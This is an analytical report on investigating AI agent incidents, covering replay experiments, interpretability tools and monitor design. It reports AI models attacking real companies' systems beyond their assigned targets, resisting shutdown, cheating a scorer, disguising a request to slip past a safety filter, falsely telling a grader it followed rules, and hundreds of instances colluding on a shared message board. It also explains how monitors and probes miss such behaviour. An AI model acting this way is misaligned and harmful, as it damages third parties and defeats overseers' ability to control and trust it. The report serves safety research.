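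| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, as we would expect from a model that already believed it. Making the real world easier to recognise would therefore have done almost nothing to fix the model. A notice about permission made a large difference, so Opus 4.7 is most likely to repeat the behaviour when it can reach a system and nobody has said that the system is off limits. An office agent with broad login rights and vague instructions is often in that position. The model should be fairly safe where the limits are explicit, although it still read pages or data in about a fifth of the replays with the notice.

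### The research model and the missing exit

The test environment shut down the internal research model's assigned target machine after 24 hours. The model then looked for the target on the real internet, decided after long deliberation that the internet was a replica, and broke into another company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

Anthropic replayed the run from that moment of recognition and let the model take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays, and never did when an invented company name replaced the real one. Prefilling its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real made it back off every time, while a statement that it was simulated made it carry on every time. A neutral prefill led it to back off in 14% of replays, so inserting a sentence may have some effect regardless of its content.

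Even if a model rarely stops within ten actions, it might not continue for long. Suppose that each stretch of ten actions carries an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that the model is still attacking after *n* stretches is then 0.945 to the power *n*, or about one half after 120 actions and about one tenth after 400. But the chances may not be independent. If a model that has rationalized ignoring one warning is more likely to do the same with the next, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth, and the answer greatly affects how much harm a single run could do.

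This model was more candid than Mythos 5. When researchers suggested that it had read the evidence in a biased way, it conceded the point at least partly every time and fully in 60% of its answers. But its candour didn't reliably change what it did next. In 225 of 300 replies, it said it would not proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it still continued the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

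In the most useful experiment, researchers changed the instructions to say that if a fault had made the task impossible, the model could end it without penalty by using a specific command and giving a valid justification. The model did this within four turns in every replay that started just after it found its target gone. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

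In another experiment, researchers replayed the deliberation and gave the model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real systems it had found, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching will sooner or later find an ambiguous system and may misjudge it.

The research model's behaviour is therefore likely to reappear wherever a task is impossible and stopping doesn't seem to be allowed. A developer could look for these conditions in ordinary programming or data work, not just in hacking tasks, and could reduce the risk by offering the model a way to give up. The offer should come early, because it worked less well once the model had put effort into finding another route.

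### Clearer instructions in an earlier case

Researchers had used the same approach on a less serious problem a year earlier. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down before they could finish. Some models disabled the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

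Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the result in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it treated finishing the problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they specified in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

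A model that resists shutdown to protect itself has a motive in almost any situation, while a model confused about priorities will resist only when two instructions conflict. The DeepMind result favours confusion as the explanation for the models tested, but does not quite prove it, because a model with a weak wish to keep running might also obey a sufficiently firm order. Palisade later reported that some newer models, including Grok 4, still interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to. As with the Claude models, the explanation for one model did not carry over to another.

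Mythos 5 is a harder case than Gemini. The model obeyed the scope reminder soon after receiving it, so the wording was clear. But it became less likely to follow the reminder as it kept working, and better wording at the start might not prevent that.

### How well a diagnosis survives a replay

It is risky to assume that whatever stops the behaviour is its cause. Canale and Soulis (2026) show why in *ReplayRCA*, which tested how well AI models diagnose failed runs. They had AI agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries, and collected 62 runs that had failed in a way the agent tended to repeat. Thirteen AI models then read each failed run, named the decisive mistake and proposed a single action to replace it.

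The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue, five times in all. As a placebo, they also did five runs that repeated the agent's original action at that step. If *s* of the five continuations succeed after the replacement and *p* succeed after the placebo, the diagnosis scores (*s* − *p*)/5.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Most of the models proposed a better email. For seven of them, all five continuations with the new email succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, so each scored 80 points. Another model blamed the refund one step earlier and proposed a different amount. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo continuations did, so it scored −60.

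In the placebo condition, the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing, and the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations because it had another try. Without that comparison, a worthless diagnosis would have looked right more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic's replays of unedited transcripts serve the same purpose.

The best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, and the agent succeeded after its corrections in 55.8% of continuations. No model's correction fixed five of the 62 failures, possibly because they involved several independent mistakes. Agreement between diagnosers was a poor substitute for replaying the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models more often than any other model did, but it ranked only eighth at repairing failures. However, the differences between the leading models could be due to chance.

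Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can work without identifying the original cause. An agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40 can be corrected at either step. Similarly, a scope reminder stops Mythos 5 without showing that it had forgotten the scope, and an exit command stops the research model without showing that the lack of one created its tendency to press on. These experiments identify conditions under which the behaviour does not occur, which helps in judging how far the misalignment extends, but the disposition may have originated much earlier, in training.

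The benchmark also had advantages that investigators of a real incident lack. Its shop was a simple program, and the researchers checked that replays reproduced every recorded result exactly. Its agents had made honest mistakes, so they had no reason to behave differently in a replay.

### What can go wrong in a replay

When a replay of a real incident runs for more than one step, its tool results are made up. A simulated server may respond too quickly or too neatly, and a model that notices this has good reason to conclude that nothing around it is real, which is the belief being investigated in the Mythos 5 case. A model hiding an aim might use the same clues to recognise the replay and behave well. Single-step replays avoid this problem, but they show only the model's next action, not what it would have led to.

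The transcript also influences the result. A replay that starts late in a run begins after the model has taken many questionable actions, and a model tends to continue what it has been doing. The 5.5% figure for the research model comes from a point after hundreds of actions against other people's systems. A model that encountered the same company at the start of a task might stop far more often. Investigators can separate the model's disposition from the effect of its earlier actions only by also running the whole task from the beginning.

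Follow-up questions have the opposite problem, because they interrupt the model's momentum and draw its attention to something it may not have been considering. Anthropic found that a general question about what was happening often produced a different answer from a direct question about the real internet. When Opus 4.7 reversed its answer about authorisation, it may have reconsidered, or it may have worked out which answer the questioner wanted. The safest evidence is a change in behaviour that occurs without questioning, as with the banner on the company's system.

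Comparing edited with unedited transcripts cancels out most of the AI grader's errors, unless the edit also influences the grader. If a transcript includes a statement that the target is fake, the grader may judge the model's next actions more leniently, much as Anthropic's monitors accepted what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings.

Large numbers of replays can also give a false sense of certainty, because the replays, like the questioning, all start from a handful of transcripts. A thousand continuations from action 67 measure the model's behaviour there very precisely, but they share the same history, so they give little evidence about its behaviour at action 900 or on another task. Anthropic noted a similar limit in its questioning, where asking again at the same points would have added little precision.

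### The model nobody could question

Investigators could not run any of these tests on the main model in the OpenAI case. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted it from research access. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but answers from one model are weak evidence about another with different training.

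The missing experiments could have answered some of the questions the transcripts left open. For example, investigators could have edited a transcript to remove the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check their methods, then replayed it. If the agents had then stopped attacking Hugging Face, that would have been strong evidence that they had been trying to fool the scorer. If they had continued, the investigators would have had to look for another motive.

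OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names difficult tasks without a safe exit as one cause of the behaviour. Before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The correlation is striking, but hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board. Replays with and without an exit command, like those Anthropic ran, would have tested the explanation directly.

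After the incident, OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the benchmark. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This is good news for ChatGPT users, but the company does not say which model it tested, and the deactivated one may not have been included. The result is also weak evidence about research models that staff run without those protections.

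OpenAI had good reasons to switch the model off. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, whose instances had gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server. In the first days nobody knew what access the agents had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model did find leftover key material and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. Few staff used the research model, so withdrawing it disrupted little everyday work.

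Questioning a model is much less dangerous than letting it work as an agent. A follow-up question or a single-step replay produces only text, and no software has to run the commands in it. Longer replays can use invented results on a computer with no network connection. The remaining risks are that someone steals the weights or that the isolation fails. Isolation failed in both companies' incidents, so that risk should be taken seriously, but it is easier to control when a few researchers are asking questions than when thousands of agents are using tools.

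*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a middle course that OpenAI took with another model that month. The company paused internal access to the long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. Staff turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

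A similar arrangement would have suited the research model once OpenAI had closed the holes in its systems. Deactivating it immediately was sensible, but keeping it from every researcher during an outside investigation is harder to justify. OpenAI can decrypt the model as long as it keeps the key, so it may only have delayed these experiments. The results would still be useful even if the model is never used again, because it may have influenced other models, for example by generating their training data. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation did not cover this possibility.

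## What interpretability shows about the caught episode

Questioning and replay depend on what a model writes or does. A developer that still has the model's weights can also examine the numbers the model computes as it works and check whether they match what it writes. If Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated while internally treating it as real, the reasoning in its other transcripts is unreliable too, and a search that relies on it could miss other harmful attempts.

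Anthropic compared what Mythos 5 and the internal research model said with what they represented internally, and found hints that the two did not fully match. The hints are weak, and most have ordinary explanations that nobody has ruled out.

### How the tools read activations

For each token of text, a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which each layer reads and updates in turn. In the first layer, the activations represent little more than the token itself. In the middle layers, they carry intermediate results, such as the topic of a passage or a possible upcoming rhyme. In the last layer, they determine the model's prediction of the next token. People usually can't interpret a single activation on its own, so researchers use tools that look for patterns across the whole list.

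The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. Researchers collect activations from texts that have some property and from similar texts that lack it, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, *w*. To score a new activation *h*, they multiply each number in *w* by the matching number in *h* and add up the results, written *w* · *h*. A score above some threshold counts as a detection. Probes take little compute to run, but each one tests for only one property that researchers chose in advance, and it may pick up information that the model holds but never uses.

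The template lens covers thousands of words at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led naturally to that word and stopped just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the final position. The template for a word *w* is

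*t*<sub>w</sub> = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ<sub>w</sub> − μ)

where μ<sub>w</sub> is the average for that word, μ is the average over all the passages, and Σ records how the activations vary together. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common, and dividing by the variation gives less weight to patterns that fluctuate a lot anyway. If an activation scores highly for "perhaps", it resembles the activations the model has when "perhaps" is about to come next.

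A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces a paragraph of text instead of a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average squared error,

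*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess. The researchers report quality as the share of the variation in activations that the guesses account for. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and perfect recovery would score 1. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The description stays readable because both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without this initial training, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

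NLAs have nonetheless led researchers to real causes. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found that the cause was prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

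### What the tools found in the two incidents

Anthropic looked for signs of doubt where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic used the template lens to look for words such as "probably" and "perhaps", and the NLA to look for descriptions indicating that the environment was real. In one passage, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page and filled in a test card number, while the NLA description referred to a real Stripe checkout page.

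Researchers also applied the NLA to the models' answers to follow-up questions, looking for signs of *rationalisation*, meaning that a model was making up an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway. They generated five descriptions of each activation and counted an answer as rationalisation only if at least three of the five sets of descriptions each flagged ten or more of its tokens.

| Text examined | Signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
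|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: sentences calling the environment simulated | Uncertainty words | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5: actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated | "This is real" | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5: answers calling its actions harmless and its environment simulated | Rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported |
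| Research model: answers that refused to attack real targets but carried on with the task | Rationalisation | 10 of 210 (5%) | No reliable signal in answers that stopped |

In the research model's original run, the NLA gave a consistent rationalisation signal at the point where the model had established that its internet access was real but was still finding reasons to continue. Elsewhere in its reasoning, the interpretability tools found no evidence that it was deliberately withholding doubts or privately believed its environment was real.

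Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. It gives them some weight because they support the same conclusion as the model's inconsistent answers under questioning. That assessment is fair, because the comparisons in the table, some of which are missing, don't support a stronger claim.

### Whether the models knew

The "this is real" signal is hard to interpret without knowing how often it appears when a model has no such belief. If the NLA gave that reading in 15% of actions regardless of what the model believed, we would expect about 35 of the 44 cases by chance. At a background rate of 2%, we would expect only about five, and the other 39 would be strong evidence of a mismatch. Anthropic could measure this rate by running the NLA on transcripts from its rebuilt capture-the-flag test, which really is simulated, and counting how often the same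 reading appears.

The NLA paper suggests that the background rate could be substantial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 thought someone was testing it. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the NLA had apparently picked up the topic.

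Examining more tokens gives more chances for a false reading. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, a 4% rate over 50 tokens would become about 18% over 250 tokens (1 − 0.96⁵), close to the 19% in the Mythos 5 run. This does not show that the 44 cases are noise, because the two signals differ and Anthropic excluded actions whose surrounding text used the word "real" or questioned whether the environment was real. But if each action includes a long stretch of reasoning, a 19% rate is weak evidence by itself.

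The verbaliser may also have inferred that the systems were real. It starts as a copy of the model it describes, and it sees one activation without the rest of the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain. When researchers showed the tool results out of context to fresh instances of Mythos 5, those instances judged most of the results to be real. A verbaliser working from an activation about a payment page also lacks context, and it might add the word "real" because most payment pages are real.

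Some of the descriptions are also ambiguous. One calls a cryptocurrency wallet real, funded and unauthenticated, which would describe a working wallet inside an exercise equally well.

NLAs sometimes invent details. For example, one NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were more often correct than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across several tokens. They could check claims about the text but not claims about a model's beliefs, because there is no independent record of what a model believed.

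Anthropic points out a simpler problem with the rationalisation signal. In these answers, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its attack afterwards, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the answer. Requiring three of five descriptions to agree does not help, because it removes random variation between descriptions but not a consistent tendency to describe arguments as excuses.

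For the same reason, the comparison with the research model's stopping answers is weak evidence about motive. An answer that ends the task contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely summarised the text would find no rationalisation there either. A better comparison would use answers in which the model argues, with good reason, that a system is simulated and is right. If the rationalisation signal disappeared in those answers, it would be much harder to explain as a summary of the text.

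The group of stopping answers may also have been too small. In 225 replies to the main follow-up question, the model ruled out attacking a real target, but it continued the task in 210 of them and stopped in only 15. If rationalisation signals were as common in the 15 stopping answers as in the other 210, where 10 showed them, the chance of finding none would be (200/210)¹⁵, or about 48%. Researchers would need about 60 stopping answers for finding none to be unlikely. Anthropic may also have used answers to other questions, but it does not give the size of the comparison group.

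The template-lens result is better evidence because it has a control. But the control rate of 8.2% is about 70% of the 11.6% that Anthropic found, so most of the signal would be there anyway. Neighbouring tokens also share much of their context, so thousands of token positions may amount to far fewer independent observations.

The lens has faults. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few words scored highly on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, so they removed those words from the vocabulary. A high score for "perhaps" can also mean that the model was considering more cautious phrasing without doubting the facts.

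With so many possible signals, some will look meaningful by chance. If a researcher tested all 12,700 words and each had a 1% chance of appearing elevated when nothing unusual was happening, about 127 would appear elevated. Uncertainty words are an obvious choice for this investigation, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the best safeguard would be to choose the words and thresholds on one incident and test them on another.

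### Timing and cause

Even a correct reading shows that a model acted knowingly only if it comes at the right moment. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to give Opus 4.6 the answer 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model confirmed that it had worked out 491 before calling the calculator and relied more on that result than on the calculator's.

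Similarly, a signal that Mythos 5's target was real would mean more if it appeared before the model decided on an attack. If it appeared only as the model read the results, the model might have registered the evidence without using it.

Researchers can test whether a signal influences behaviour by changing the signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a poem in which Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description to refer to a mouse, passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common choices. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

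Anthropic could make a similar edit to the Mythos 5 run, replacing "real" with "simulated" in the descriptions. If the model then became more confident in what it wrote about the simulation, the signal would have been affecting its judgement. Its actions might not change, since in earlier replays they often stayed the same even when the model had convincing evidence of a real system. Anthropic has so far reported no such experiment on the incidents.

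When the NLA detects nothing, that is also weak evidence that nothing is there. On a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly mentioned it. Often the NLA did not detect it even on tokens right next to those remarks. Finding no hidden doubts in most of the research model's reasoning therefore does not show that there were none.

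These tools might not detect a well-practised habit. Gurnee and colleagues found that models do much of their routine processing without using the representations that a lens detects, and they warn that a strongly reinforced misaligned behaviour might work the same way. If training had taught a model to treat every unfamiliar system as part of an exercise, the model might never consider that a system could be real.

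### Reckless episodes in Mythos Preview

Anthropic had drawn a much firmer conclusion from interpretability a few months earlier. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April 2026, describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model took reckless actions and tried to hide them. In one, a safety filter stopped the model from starting a program with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the request. The filter blocked that attempt too.

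The main tool in this study was a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into a small number of learned patterns called features. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic found which features mattered by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each one would alter the model's behavior.

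Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the episodes. The system card concludes that the early versions knew their actions were deceptive, even where their reasoning left this unclear. Anthropic used gradients, which makes the case stronger than showing only that the features were present. But a feature named "avoiding suspicion" could also activate because the model is processing a disguised command, regardless of how it judges the disguise.

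In the permissions episode, the model's written reasoning is better evidence than the interpretability features. The model called the block appropriate and then disguised its next attempt, which shows that it understood the restriction. The features would add most in episodes where the reasoning is ambiguous, but in those episodes there is nothing else to check them against.

A third kind of evidence comes from a training run of the same model. The task forbade macros, which are short stored programs, but the model used one and added a line to its script claiming that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model never mentioned one. The false line alone makes deception plausible, and the descriptions add a possible target. Knowing the target would help investigators judge how far the misalignment extends, because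 a model trying to fool graders should behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

Anthropic made a similar claim in Mythos 5's system card, before it disclosed the incidents. It said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users, and that interpretability showed the model was aware these actions were transgressive. This makes knowing misconduct in the PyPI run more plausible but does not establish it. A model can recognise that publishing malicious code is an attack and still treat the victim as imaginary, since capture-the-flag tasks are designed for attacking imaginary victims.

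### Turning one episode into a detector

A signal from a caught episode would be more useful if investigators could search for it elsewhere. NLAs are too slow for this because they generate about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The research model's debate about whether the internet was real took roughly 50,000 tokens on its own. Checking only 50 tokens in each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged for signs of internet access would require generating about 230 billion tokens.

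Investigators could instead use the NLA to find a promising signal, then train a linear probe to detect it. They would compare activations from the places where the signal appeared with activations from ordinary transcripts, and use the resulting direction to score everything else. If the developer had not saved the activations from old transcripts, it would have to run the model over them again, but each score would take almost no additional compute. Anthropic already monitored activations at large scale during RL as part of its assessment of Mythos Preview.

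One episode is a poor basis for such a probe. Every positive example from the PyPI run also involves hacking, package repositories and an unusually long transcript, so the probe could be detecting any of these instead. More tokens from the same run would not fix this. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the open-weight models covered by *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. When there are fewer examples than numbers, some direction almost always separates two groups perfectly, even if researchers assigned the examples to the groups at random, so perfect accuracy on the training examples would not be evidence that the probe works.

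Edited replays partly solve this problem. Researchers can train a probe on pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether a security certificate looks real, so the probe can't rely on differences in topic or length. But it would learn to recognise evidence that a system is real. To train a probe to detect when a model is knowingly rationalising, researchers would need examples in which they were sure it was doing so, and the caught episode provides none.

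The distinction matters because a probe may respond to what a text contains rather than what the model is considering. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript code and asked it to imagine the code was in Python. A lens closely related to the template lens then detected "python" much more strongly. They also tested a linear probe for Python, from which they had removed the patterns the lens reads. Its response barely changed, although it responded strongly to real Python code. A probe trained on transcripts with real internet access might likewise detect the access but not whether the model had thought about it.

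Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to stop users from getting help with attacks. When it applied probe classifiers to the models' own actions in the three main incidents, they flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript. But many of those turns came before the model had reached the public internet, when it was attacking the targets it was supposed to attack. The probes detected hacking in the models' own actions, but they did not distinguish permitted hacking from the kind investigators were looking for.

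Tools that answer questions about activations are also less reliable outside their training examples. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to do this on a narrow set of questions, small changes in wording shifted the models' scores by as much as ten percentage points. Transfer to related models may be easier. The researchers got good results using an NLA trained on one version of a model to read other versions, though they did not study this carefully.

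### A false-positive calculation

Even a probe that transfers well will raise many false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose 100 of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search contain the behaviour, and a probe catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless transcripts. It would find 90 real cases and raise about 481,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 5,300 would be correct.

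Narrowing the search first reduces false alarms. If all 100 cases were among the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, the same probe would raise only about 9,200 false alarms. A second check could then review the alerts. The last row of the table assumes that this check keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms.

| Search | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
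|---|---|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 90 | 481,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 90 | 9,200 | 1 in 103 |
| The same 9.2 million, with a second check | 81 | 92 | 47% |

At the final figure, people could read every alert, but that figure holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the second check is an AI model that reads the chain of thought, it may miss exactly the cases where the monitored model has argued convincingly that nothing is real.

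Investigators would also have to show that the false-alarm rate is as low as one in a thousand. To be 95% confident of that, they would need to test about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm. The NLA raised two alerts in 50 coding transcripts, a rate of 4%, which is far above one in a thousand. At that rate, a search of the 9.2 million transcripts would raise about 368,000 false alarms.

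A probe could still help decide which transcripts to read first, since that only requires real cases to score higher than most others, not a reliable yes or no. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, similarly predicts that the related lens will be a useful but limited tool for investigating unusual behaviour, for example by suggesting hypotheses.

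Any such probe would also have to improve on simpler methods. One of Anthropic's text-based monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would have hidden the research model's attack, though, because the monitor noticed that attack only after the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents without reading any activations.

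## Signs that several instances acted together

An agent that seems to be acting alone may be doing one part of a project shared with other instances. Stopping its run ends the attempt if it is alone, but if not, other instances can carry on from what it found.

Coordination also affects how to interpret the number of incidents. If seven hundred agents each decided separately to attack a company, that would be strong evidence of a shared disposition. If one agent began and the others followed, it would mostly be evidence of how readily instances follow each other.

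### How instances can act together

Open messages are the easiest kind of coordination to recognise, because anyone who finds them can read them. Instances can also leave files, accounts or passwords that later runs pick up, whether or not the first instance meant to help. In principle, they could hide signals in ordinary-looking text. Copies of one model may also act alike without any contact.

| Kind | Evidence that would reveal it | What could look the same |
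|---|---|---|
| Open messages | The message, matched to the runs that wrote and read it | Notes an agent left for its own later use |
| Shared files or traces | A run uses an account or file that only another run could have made | Material that both runs found in a public place |
| Hidden signals | Readers act differently when someone rewords a message but keeps its meaning | Clumsy rewording that confuses the readers |
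| Acting alike without contact | Isolated instances make the same choice, and do so more often when told that other copies are choosing too | Identical habits, with no thought of other copies |

Instances *collude* when they use messages between them to work against the people overseeing them. Messages between agents are not misconduct in themselves, and OpenAI's incident report treats them as a source of risk rather than a fault.

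### The message board at OpenAI

The agents at OpenAI began leaving each other notes two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a request in the shared internal store where agents got their software packages. The next day, other agents began finding such notes, and over time they added their own. According to OpenAI, the company had given the agents a shared login to the store, so they did not have to break into anything to leave notes there.

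Staff found the board on June 27 while following up a security alert, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI wiped the board in early July by replacing the store, but agents re-created it by another method, Scientific American reported. The new instances could not remember the old board, but OpenAI says some of the research model's training took place while the board existed. Training may therefore have taught the model to look for other agents in the store, a habit that deleting the messages would not have removed.

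The main July board started late on July 8, when an agent decided its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of July 13, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Division of labour

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger *budget* (the computation it could use before its run ended). The founder sent it a file of research notes, and the new agent took over the work as a coordinator. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others, so the coordinator influenced agents it had never contacted.

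The agents developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared equipment and posted HOLD or VETO to stop each other from acting. These rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents started signing messages cryptographically. Nineteen published keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages.

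The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a small side project. On July 10, one agent found working credentials for the site and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that exposed data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on the servers. It and several others then assigned agents to separate parts of the attack.

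Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Participation had been about 20% until an agent confirmed that the flaw worked. About 700 agents joined in all, so roughly 200 must have come from outside this group.

The 90% figure suggests that very little held instances of this model back once they had joined such a group. It does not mean that nine in ten instances would attack a company, because these agents had already found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, and had stayed for hours. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that attacked were at most a few per cent of the total, but most of the others may never have had the same opportunity.

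Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that only further experiments could show how much the coordination helped. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the runs ended them. The stopped agents included all eleven that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, but so many ordinary participants had also stopped that no one can tell how much the attack depended on its coordinators.

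### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the research required agents to put their own tasks at risk. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so the agent could not see how the scorer checked it. Several agents therefore set up scripts to report to the board after submission, although a faulty script could have caused them to fail. On July 11 one of these scripts revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that wrote it could not benefit, because its run was over.

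Other agents tried to crash parts of their own test environments to see what would happen. One volunteer announced such an experiment and never reported back. Its transcript ends just afterwards, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its promise, saying the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm this.

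Some agents described their actions as altruistic, but many of the volunteers thought they had already lost, because they had seen the answer in a way they expected the scorer to reject. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Giving up a chance they considered worthless is weak evidence of loyalty. Researchers could learn more by making the same request to instances that still expect to succeed.

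The evidence for a general willingness to help is better. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, even though sharing used budget they could have spent on themselves. The investigators noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### Why agents joined, and the few that held back

An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 joining agents and found that nearly all wanted information about the scorer. Of the 100, 66 were also interested in shared credentials or infrastructure, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most of the 100 apparently didn't need loyalty to the group to join, because they all faced the same obstacle and expected the same information to help.

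The assignments suggest a different problem, which is that an agent trained to collaborate may treat a message from a peer as an instruction, even when the peer has no authority. A developer could reduce that risk by controlling who can write to its agents, but this would do less about agents that look for allies. Investigators could test which explanation fits by giving an isolated agent access to an empty message board. An agent that merely follows instructions should ignore the board, while one that wants allies should post.

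Very few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another thought that rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines would be a serious ethical risk and decided not to, but it continued to use stolen credentials.

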